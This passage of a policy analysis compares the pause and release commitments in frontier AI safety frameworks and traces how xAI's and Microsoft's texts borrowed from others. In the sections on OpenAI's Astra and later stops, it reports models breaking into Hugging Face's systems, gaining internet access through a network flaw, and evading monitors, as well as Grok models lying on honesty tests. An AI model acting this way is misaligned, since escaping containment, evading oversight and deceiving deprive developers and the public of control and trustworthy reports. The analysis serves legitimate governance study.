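Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks have no emergency exception like the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The two companies have less need for one because they can avoid stopping by deciding that their safeguards are appropriate or sufficient. They can also amend their frameworks. Microsoft commits to publishing material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, so it could act on a weaker clause for up to a month before outsiders knew. Anthropic's 2023 policy required publication before a change took effect.

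### Anthropic and Microsoft in February 2026

Anthropic's promise was most detailed in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, but only ones that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no such measure was possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

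Anthropic also promised to compare any model in training with the one it couldn't protect. If the new model was at least as capable, it said, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Of the clauses compared here, this one left the company the least room to avoid a pause.

Under version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If *L* stands for such a lead, the promise becomes (*C* ∧ ¬*S* ∧ *L*) → ¬*A*. Outsiders can't easily check whether *L* is true, because they would have to know how capable every company's unreleased models are.

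Anthropic's stated reason, that a pause by one developer wouldn't stop the others, is partly convincing. An honest conditional promise is also better than an absolute one that the company expects to break. But if every leading company reasons this way, none has to pause in a close race, because none has a significant lead. A close race is also when companies are most tempted to cut back on safety work.

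In the same month, Microsoft republished its framework without changing its own promise. If it identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will "pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk". The promise has no condition about competitors. On paper, Microsoft now has the stronger commitment, even though its framework came later and borrowed so much.

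However, comparing only the conditions would be unfair to Anthropic. Its earlier pledge named a security standard, so people could have seen if the company broke the pledge. Microsoft can keep its pledge by judging that a risk is sufficiently mitigated, and few people could show that it was wrong, so the pledge is easy to renew.

### The leeway in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's texts

For models at the critical level in any tracked category, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. This rule is less absolute than it looks, because the halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard down. A separate rule requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, the same undefined standard as for release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its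 Preparedness Framework* objected to this phrase at the high level, arguing that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability and therefore tells readers almost nothing.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer develops or releases a model with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The requirements for confirmation and public acknowledgment make this exception narrower than Anthropic's condition about a lead. OpenAI's leadership can also accept any remaining risk.

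Google DeepMind avoids the language of stopping. In the September 2025 version of its framework that METR quotes, a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level poses an acceptable risk for further development or deployment "if, for example," Google DeepMind judges the mitigations adequate. The words "for example" allow for other grounds that the framework doesn't list. The rule for external deployment is firmer, since the governance body must first approve the safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying mitigations before a model reaches a threshold, which would make a sudden halt less likely to be needed.

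The law adds some pressure to these promises. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This covers more actions than Amazon's clause, although each company defines its own risk tiers. SB 53 has no general rule for when to stop, but it makes a large developer's published promise to pause legally binding, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague words like "appropriate".

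### How OpenAI applied its rules to Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first critical model, shows what a company does when its own condition is met. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

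Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, while work that already met them could continue. The controls included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

The capability threshold was not the only cause of OpenAI's precautions, which makes the case harder to interpret. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI had already stopped some research while it repaired its defences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for deployment. The company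 gave both the break-in and the early findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused. Monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models did.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were already good enough for release. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it escaped a well-defended browser's isolation and ran commands on the underlying computer.

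The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and monitoring was one of the main protections OpenAI relied on. Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

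OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI therefore accepted some commercial cost at release as well as during training.

OpenAI acted before it was certain, told the public within a day, and held back both training and advanced access. On a strict reading of its commitment, though, it should have halted all further development of a critical model until it had specified a critical standard. Instead, it continued some training and wrote new requirements as it went. OpenAI can reply that Astra wasn't formally critical until 1 September, and that it had set out the requirements by then. Because OpenAI decides both when a model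 becomes critical and when the safeguards suffice, it could announce both on the same day, so the strict halt never clearly applied.

OpenAI had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It promised a revision in August, but appears not to have published one before or since it designated Astra. The critical standard appears in blog posts about one model, not in the framework.

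### The same model at Microsoft or Amazon

If Microsoft had trained Astra, the model would probably have qualified for the critical cyber grade, which requires Microsoft's highest level of security. The high grade already covers the discovery of new chains of unknown flaws, and a model that attacks a hardened browser by itself could probably enable an expert to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, which meets the critical threshold. But Microsoft assigns grades only after a deeper assessment and has no rule for a model whose grade is still uncertain, so on 7 August its framework would have required strong baseline security and further testing, but not a pause.

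Before release, Microsoft would have had to bring Astra's score down to medium. That would have been difficult if the testers counted every successful jailbreak. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. This calculation shows that the result would depend on how Microsoft counted filters, account bans and restricted access. It doesn't estimate the actual risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals. Microsoft's executives would also have had to conclude that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

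Whether Microsoft had to pause development would have depended on its own opinion of the safeguards. If it had been as confident as OpenAI was on 1 September, it could have continued training. But if it had decided in August that it couldn't yet contain the model, its clause would have required it to stop both development and deployment, which is more than OpenAI did.

Amazon's cyber threshold is lower, and Astra would almost certainly have crossed it, since a moderately skilled person could ask the model to find and exploit new flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol may have crossed it too, because OpenAI rated it high, a grade that includes automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. In that case, Amazon would have had to add safeguards earlier, but Astra's greater ability would not have triggered further requirements, because Amazon has only one cyber threshold.

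Amazon's framework would have required keeping Astra from the public until its safeguards passed their evaluation, and the restricted release might have met that requirement. It would not have required any of OpenAI's pauses in training. G42's clause is closer to what happened in August because it requires capabilities work to stop when security is inadequate. However, G42's levels address theft, while OpenAI was also trying to contain its models.

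Amazon's promise covers models "developed by Amazon". Microsoft's covers its own models and any other company's model that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Neither promise applies to a model that the company only hosts for another developer.

### Stops without a capability threshold

OpenAI's next two decisions to pause or delay work on its models had little to do with the thresholds in its framework. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the company's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the new version had become more persistent at completing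 tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In both cases OpenAI responded to what a model did, or might do without permission, rather than to a new level of ability. A capability threshold would have been a poor trigger, because two equally capable models can differ greatly in how well they respect limits. OpenAI has started to change its procedures accordingly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

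This reverses the default in the older if-then form, which lets a company proceed until a test shows a dangerous capability. The newer rule requires evidence of safety before the company may proceed, whatever the capability tests show. It is stricter as written, but it again depends on what OpenAI accepts as enough evidence. The company has described its safety cases as a goal it is still working towards, and it has not yet put the practice into a published framework.

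OpenAI has also proposed extending the older form to the whole industry. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 1 December, describes a plan under which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The plan is meant to keep cautious companies from losing business to careless ones, the problem that led Anthropic to make its own pause conditional. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. Astra might have struggled to meet that requirement, because OpenAI found it harder to monitor than its predecessor.

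## xAI's framework and its different sources

xAI is the weakest case for the claim that later companies copied Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has published four versions of its framework. It built the first mainly around public benchmarks, and later took definitions from Californian law and the EU Code of Practice, crediting both in footnotes. Some 2026 reports call the company SpaceXAI, as Axios did in *Scoop* (2026), a July report on its Grok 4.5 model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that this is a trading name of XAI LLC and that the company uses both names.

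### The February 2025 draft

xAI's draft divided severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and did not use Critical Capability Levels or tracked categories. It focused on requests that could foreseeably lead to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's first policy dealt with much larger disasters.

xAI started from tests, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind first described dangerous abilities in words and then looked for tests of them. xAI listed six public benchmarks for malicious use and gave each a limit of "X%", with an example figure. Six months later, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gave that model's scores on five of them with its safeguards removed. The sixth score, for ProtocolQA, appears in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

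| Benchmark | Example limit in the draft | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: practical laboratory problems | 15% | 22.1%, expert virologists | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio: hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 87% |
| ProtocolQA: repairing faulty laboratory procedures (multiple choice) | 50% | 79%, human experts | 76% |
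| BioLP-bench: finding mistakes in laboratory procedures (open answers) | 20% | 38.4%, experts | 47% |
| Cybench: capture-the-flag challenges | 30% | 35%, best model of 2024 | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber: hazardous knowledge of cyberattacks | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 79% |

Each of xAI's six example limits is below a score that experts or an existing model had already reached. Google DeepMind, by contrast, sets its thresholds above what current models can do, so that it has time to prepare. xAI didn't specify which version of the model its limits applied to. They make more sense as scores that Grok should stay under once its safeguards are on, which would make them most similar to OpenAI's post-mitigation score. If xAI meant the model without safeguards, Grok 4 exceeded all six.

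For loss of control, xAI's example limit was that a model should lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, an honesty test. xAI also suggested measuring a model's "utility functions", meaning the values its choices reveal. For example, a model should not tend to prefer outcomes that give it coercive power over others. It should also score above 0.2 for corrigibility, which here means not protecting its values from being changed.

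These tests came mostly from academic research. xAI's reference lists show that the researcher Dan Hendrycks co-authored both MASK and the Virology Capabilities Test. The draft's security goal is closer to the source frameworks, though it takes up only one sentence of the eight-page document. The goal is to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing Grok, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also concentrates on attackers such as criminals and terrorists.

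### The rule on scores and its exception

xAI wrote that "safeguards are adequate only if" Grok's scores on the relevant benchmarks are within the limits. Let *A* mean that the safeguards against malicious use are adequate, *s*₁ to *s*₆ be Grok's scores and *t*₁ to *t*₆ the limits. The rule is then *A* → (*s*₁ ≤ *t*₁ ∧ … ∧ *s*₆ ≤ *t*₆). A single score over its limit shows that the safeguards are inadequate, but six scores within the limits don't prove that they are adequate.

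xAI also intended to have adequate safeguards before making Grok generally available and, for loss of control, before using it widely inside the company. Together, the rule and this intention form an if-then commitment. If a score is over the limit, xAI holds back the model. Training can continue, but the part on loss of control is broader than Amazon's clause, which covers only public deployment.

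xAI followed this rule with an exception, saying it was "conceivable" that the benefits of some types of release would outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. It gave the sensible example of a model that poses a high risk of cyber misuse but would help defenders more than attackers. Microsoft weighs benefits in addition to its limit on scores, whereas xAI could use them as a reason to release a model that had exceeded a limit. xAI didn't name anyone to make that decision or promise to tell the public about it.

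The rule had no practical effect. xAI left the choice of benchmarks and limits to a future version, which it promised within three months, and applied the draft only to models "not currently in development". According to training dates that xAI published in December, Grok 4 had been in training since about September 2024, so the draft didn't cover it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading companies usually publish with a model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The deadline for the new version had already passed. The first model on xAI's list to begin training after the draft was Grok 4.1, and a new framework was in force by the time xAI released it.

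### Critics and defenders of the draft

In an online discussion soon after publication, a defender of the draft argued that its limits were concrete, not extremely high and tied to the best tests available, and that critics should not group it with Meta's framework. One critic accepted this, agreed that the example figures looked reasonably low and withdrew an earlier objection, but still worried about how xAI would measure the scores. A model that has learned to refuse will refuse most of a benchmark's questions and get a low score, even if a skilled attacker could easily get the answers out of it. The critic wanted a capable red team to try to break the safeguards, and either fail or need so much effort that the model was no help.

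AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, makes a similar point about the draft's limits. It argues that once a model has a dangerous ability, what matters is how well its safeguards withstand attack, which a score on a fixed set of questions can't measure. OpenAI had dropped its post-mitigation scores because of similar doubts about retesting.

Numbers make a promise easier to check. Anyone can compare a score of 43 per cent with a limit of 30, whereas nobody can prove that Microsoft has failed to mitigate a risk "sufficiently". The numbers in xAI's draft were only examples, though, so outsiders could not hold the company to them.

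### Two release criteria in August 2025

The framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August replaced the example limits with two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on MASK must be below 1 in 2. xAI planned to add limits for other benchmarks later. The framework kept all of the draft's tests for malicious use except ProtocolQA but no longer gave them limits, and it set no numerical limit for cyberattacks.

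xAI wrote the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They go with a list of steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which xAI restricts its models' help: planning, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining materials, understanding how a pathogen's traits can be altered, and laboratory methods. xAI credits the list to work with SecureBio, RAND, the US standards institute NIST and EBRC, a research consortium in engineering biology. AI-powered filters watch conversations for these topics and stop the model from answering.

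An answer rate measures how often the safeguards fail on a particular set of questions, not whether the model has a dangerous capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon would meet xAI's criterion if it refused 96 of 100 restricted questions, and so would a model that knew no biology but refused just as often. The two would pose different risks if someone stole the weights, because the thief could remove the safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon first assess what a model can do and then decide what protection it needs. xAI also tests Grok's capabilities without safeguards, but it doesn't use any of those results as a criterion for release.

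An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers try 100 jailbreaks, of which 99 never work and one works every time. The average answer rate is 1 per cent, well within the limit, yet anyone who learns the one that works can get every answer. AI Lab Watch made the same objection and noted that xAI hadn't specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks.

In its own assessment of Grok 4, xAI found that the model's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and gave this as the reason for its filters. This makes it hard to accept the argument from some of xAI's defenders that refusals are safety theatre because withholding a nerve-gas formula makes no meaningful difference to the risk.

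In the MASK test, testers put the model in a situation where lying would be useful, then ask it about the same fact in a neutral setting and compare the answers. In an example from AI Lab Watch, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model is dishonest if it has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. The benchmark's announcement, *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, presents it as a way to track lying and "only a first step".

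A model can meet xAI's criterion while lying on 49 per cent of MASK's questions, and its other answers needn't be honest. AI Lab Watch reports that Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied on 63 per cent, answered honestly on 14 per cent, and was evasive or had no clear belief on 23 per cent. MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie because its instructions push it to. Loss of control is a greater concern with a model that lies for its own purposes, and such a model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. xAI acknowledges in the framework that models may act differently when they recognise a test, so a low MASK score is weak evidence about loss of control.

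xAI also weakened the rule that connected scores to decisions. In the draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" scores stayed within the limits. In August, xAI wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend on" a model's performance, and kept the exception for releases with large benefits. It made a similar change to its emergency plans. In the draft, it would shut down a system temporarily if leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. In August, it "may" do so.

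### Grok's results against the limits

xAI published model cards for five Grok models while these criteria were in force. The table gives the MASK results and the closest available figures for restricted questions.

| Model and date of card | Dishonesty on MASK (limit: below 50%) | Restricted biology and chemistry questions (limit: below 5% answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | No figure |
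| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | No figure |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | No figure |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Filter missed 3% in biology and 0% in chemistry; 20% and 12% under prompt injection |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% on a modified version | No figure |

Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, exceeded xAI's honesty limit six days after the company published the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention the limit. It argues that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, and notes that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in every dangerous area tested. Both points are relevant to the risk, but the criterion had no exemption for coding or weaker models. AI Lab Watch called the release a violation. xAI could have argued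 in the card that its framework allowed benefits to outweigh a benchmark result, but it didn't.

Grok 4 Fast met xAI's limit on dishonesty only when it reasoned before answering. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that a short instruction to be truthful cut dishonesty to 21 per cent with reasoning and to 54 per cent, still over the limit, without it. xAI left the instruction out of the version it deployed, so developers had to add it. Yet a month earlier xAI had written in its framework that it used system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users.

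With reasoning, Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. MASK has about 1,000 questions. If they are a random sample of similar situations, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points, so the result can't show with any confidence that the model's underlying rate was below the limit. xAI wrote that training for honesty had reduced lying, but Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4.

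Grok 4.1's card also has the only figures close to the other criterion. They cover only the input filter, so the whole system may have answered fewer questions than the filter let through if the model refused some of them. The filter alone blocked enough direct questions to meet the limit, but it didn't block enough when attackers used prompt injection, which hides or disguises a request among other instructions. In those tests, the model would have had to refuse many of the remaining questions for the system to stay under 5 per cent. xAI didn't compare these figures with its limit.

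The same card corrects xAI's earlier report that its models answered almost no harmful requests in tests covering six languages. Those tests had used only English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 per cent of the harmful requests. The requests cover crimes in general, so the results don't show whether the model met the biology and chemistry criterion, but they do show that a rate close to zero can depend heavily on which questions the testers ask. AI Lab Watch found another sign of this when Grok 4 explained how to make sarin, a nerve agent, after xAI had reported near-perfect refusals. The model later stopped doing so.

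The April 2026 results in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) looked better for honesty, although xAI had modified the test, and the card has no number for restricted questions. The card also contains the clearest example of vocabulary shared with the leading companies. It reports "pre-mitigation performance" and describes xAI's safeguards as appropriate for the model's "capability threshold". But xAI's framework at the time defined no capability thresholds, and the card gives no grade before or after mitigation. These terms were common across the industry by then, so xAI did not necessarily take them directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

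xAI had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so it compared Grok 4.20 with other companies' models. Grok 4.20 completed 53 per cent of the Cybench challenges, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. xAI judged that the new model did not substantially increase the risk because it did not exceed the current frontier. By that reasoning, the acceptable level of capability rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model, much as it does under Microsoft's baseline for uplift.

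### California's definition of catastrophe

xAI (2025) dated its third version 30 December and renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It kept both release criteria unchanged. Most of the other text is also the same, and a footnote from the August version, complete with its page number, appears by mistake in the middle of a sentence about BioLP-bench.

The main changes reflect California's SB 53. xAI replaced its own scale of disaster with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which it quotes in a footnote. The law sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which covers smaller disasters than xAI's earlier figure of 100 deaths. The definition covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with CBRN weapons, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful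 human oversight, or escapes control.

xAI also added a review of risks such as evasion of oversight before it uses a model extensively inside the company. Among its reference points it named NIST's risk management framework, an international standard for AI management systems and the Frontier Model Forum's advice on red-teaming. It didn't name Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's frameworks, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, so some of their ideas may have reached xAI that way.

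### European terms in June 2026

The fourth version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, is largely a new document. Its sections on assessing, accepting and reducing risks omit the 1-in-20 and 1-in-2 limits and name no benchmarks. It also drops the list of steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and the names of the organisations that helped to write that list.

xAI now organises the framework around four systemic risks: CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. One footnote attributes the terminology to the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, and another cites the same chapter for the choice of the four domains. xAI also uses the Code's language for the stages of its process, from "systemic risk scenarios" to a "systemic risk acceptance determination", and for what it may do with a model, such as "making available on the market".

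xAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Microsoft had used nearly the same words in February. Harmful manipulation had been in Google DeepMind's framework since September 2025. A reader who compared the companies' documents without the footnotes might wrongly conclude that xAI had copied from both.

The 2026 version has a much broader halting condition than the earlier ones. xAI will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, whereas its earlier criteria applied only to deployment. xAI also promises a margin of safety and a full risk assessment at least once a year, but it doesn't specify what result would make a risk unacceptable. The framework refers to "risk tiers" without describing them and to deciding "whether a threshold has been reached"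 without giving a threshold. In August 2025, outsiders could see that a model had exceeded a limit, although xAI released it anyway. Under the 2026 version, only xAI can tell when it has found an unacceptable risk.

xAI gives no reason for dropping the numbers. They were poor measures of catastrophic risk, and AI Lab Watch had argued that meeting them was little evidence of safety. They were also the part of the framework that had shown most clearly when a model fell short, and SB 53 had since made it riskier for a company to publish a limit and then ignore it.

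The cyber section also reflects how quickly models improved. In December, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy because outside tests had placed its models below a human professional. By June, xAI wrote that frontier models could already give "meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting weaknesses and in planning attacks. It added stricter testing, filters and monitoring, but set no capability threshold at which these would have to be strengthened.

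xAI released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August, so neither had to meet the old criteria. The Grok 4.6 card includes a test called "MASK-Rectified" and a section on refusing requests about CBRN weapons. xAI can still publish such results, but its framework no longer has a limit to compare them with. The company has also become more concerned about refusing too much. In a post about Grok's use in biology, SpaceXAI rates the harm from refusing routine, helpful biological work "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". The question set it developed with SecureBio included harmless questions as well as restricted ones, so xAI could have set a limit on wrongful refusals alongside the limit on dangerous answers.

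## Direct copying or common sources

xAI named the EU Code of Practice as a source, which settles where much of its 2026 terminology came from. The similarities among the frameworks of 2024 and early 2025 are harder to trace, because few companies named their sources and several organisations were publishing advice for all of them.

### What points to copying

The best evidence of copying is an acknowledgement, such as OpenAI's footnote crediting Meta's framework. In its 2026 framework, Microsoft names the Seoul commitments, the Frontier Model Forum, RAND and the US standards institute NIST, but not OpenAI, whose grading system it shares. The omission is weak evidence that Microsoft did not copy OpenAI, since companies have commercial reasons not to credit competitors.

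When a framework does not acknowledge a source, a match with an earlier framework is stronger evidence of copying the less likely it is to happen by chance. If a company would write a certain phrase or number with probability *c* when copying and *i* when working independently, the match multiplies the odds of copying by *c*/*i*. Suppose, for illustration, that one in three companies working independently would choose to test every three months and one in fifty would choose to test after a sixfold increase. If a company that copied always kept both figures, the three-month interval would multiply the odds by three and the sixfold figure by fifty. An unexplained number or an odd phrase is therefore stronger evidence than a sensible idea that anyone might have.

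Publication dates can sometimes show whether a company copied directly or through an intermediary, which this reasoning can't. Naver published its sixfold figure in June 2024, before METR published its first comparison of the source frameworks in August. Naver therefore can't have taken the figure from that comparison, and the most likely source is Google DeepMind's own text.

G42's source is less clear. One of its biological thresholds is met when a model enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon. OpenAI's 2023 framework also used an introductory biology course as an example, so the detail probably began there. By February 2025, however, G42 could easily have picked it up second-hand.

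### The British menu and the Seoul commitments

The UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's policy came out. The first of the document's nine processes is "responsible capability scaling". Under this process, a company assesses a model's risks before developing it, sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to mitigations at each threshold, and prepares to pause if it reaches a threshold without the mitigations in place. The government called the document a potential menu for leading companies and did not recommend any particular combination of processes. It drew on practices that some companies already followed and on proposals from academics and civil society.

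The government's paper may explain parts of Microsoft's framework that OpenAI's framework doesn't. It advised companies to consider a model's benefits when assessing its risks, and to reassess the "residual risk" after mitigation. Microsoft likewise weighs a model's benefits against any residual risk. The paper also suggested "intentionally lower buffer thresholds" that would prompt action before a model became too dangerous, a possible origin of Microsoft's unexplained "safety buffer". These ideas are common in risk management, though, so Microsoft could have found them in many other places.

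Most companies did not adopt the paper's strictest advice, which was to define thresholds by specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to adopt part of this menu by a deadline. That deadline explains why so many frameworks came out around February 2025, and Microsoft writes that its framework "has its genesis" in the commitments. They may also explain why Microsoft's pause clause isn't tied to a grade. OpenAI's 2023 limit on further development depended on a model's score, while the companies at Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk, which is closer to the Seoul wording. It seems to have taken its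 scale from OpenAI and its condition for pausing from Seoul.

The Seoul text can't be the reason most companies defined their thresholds by capability, because it also allowed thresholds based on estimated risk or other measures.

### METR's list and template

METR had proposed such policies in 2023. In August 2024 it published a comparison of the three existing policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which listed their contents for companies that had just promised to write their own. The December 2025 edition has nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment mitigations, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of capabilities, timing of evaluations, accountability and updates. Because METR derived the list from the three companies' policies, a company that followed it was borrowing from them indirectly.

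METR's template for developers behind the frontier contains whole sentences with blanks for the company to fill in. The template is undated, but it cites work from December 2024, so METR may have written it while Microsoft was preparing its first framework. Several phrases in the template closely resemble phrases in Microsoft's 2026 text.

| Subject | METR's template | Microsoft's framework, February 2026 |
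|---|---|---|
| Drawing out a model's abilities | Use "a multi-agent setup" and "whatever tools and plugins" give the best chance of success | Use "a multi-agent setup" and "whichever tools and plugins" give the best performance |
| Reporting failures | Tasks the model "robustly cannot complete" | Tasks the model "robustly fails to complete" |
| Sincerity of the tests | "A good-faith attempt to determine what capabilities our models could have" | "A good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model" |
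| Protection against theft | "Most cybercrime organizations or insider threats" | "Most cybercrime groups and insider threats" |
| Changes to the framework | "Any updates to our practices will be reviewed" and approved by a committee | "Any updates to our practices will be reviewed" by the Chief Responsible AI Officer |

So many matches are unlikely to be due to chance, especially in sentences that serve the same purpose. Because the date is missing, METR could in principle have borrowed from Microsoft, or both could have used an older text. But METR wrote the template for companies to adapt, so Microsoft more likely used it or something closely related.

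The template could also be the source of the screening step that Microsoft added to OpenAI's scheme. METR proposed that developers start with cheap benchmarks of general and hazardous abilities, and test a model thoroughly only if it reached a set score on one of them. Microsoft also starts with general benchmarks, and does a deeper assessment only if a model shows frontier capabilities. Both call for repeating some of the tests at least every six months to catch improvements made after the original training.

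METR also passed on other companies' ideas. Its template calls for a new evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute, the figure Anthropic used in 2023. It also suggests LiveCodeBench as a test for AI research, a benchmark Magic was already using as its trigger.

The template may also help explain the oddly low example limits in xAI's draft. METR recommended setting the first benchmark limits well below the scores of human experts and existing models, as xAI did. Both documents give the same expert scores for two tests, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because the scores come from the benchmarks themselves. Low limits make sense in METR's scheme because a model that reaches one only has to undergo more careful testing. xAI used its limits to decide whether safeguards were adequate, so if it did take the idea from METR, it changed the limits'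 purpose.

Microsoft left out the strongest controls in METR's template. Under the template, an internal committee and an outside organisation would both have to approve the argument that the next round of training was safe. At Microsoft, executives make the deployment decision. The template would also require a developer to halt frontier development if it couldn't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its evaluation, while Microsoft's pause clause has no deadline.

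METR also worked with Amazon to review the tests of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite. Amazon had already published its framework by then, so those reviews can't explain the framework's wording.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is another route by which ideas could spread, because its members include the three companies that wrote the source frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is dated 7 February, within days of several later frameworks. It compares four kinds of threshold:

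- Compute thresholds depend on the computing power used in training. They are easy to measure but can miss small dangerous models, so the Forum recommends them only as a first filter.
- Risk thresholds set an acceptable probability and scale of harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures. The Forum considers them the most direct measure but too hard to estimate for AI at present.
- Capability thresholds describe abilities that would make a model unacceptably risky without mitigation. The Forum regards them as an effective compromise and notes that companies use them most often.
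- Outcome-based thresholds start from an intolerable result and the scenarios that could lead to it. The Forum's example is Meta's approach, which Meta had announced only four days earlier.

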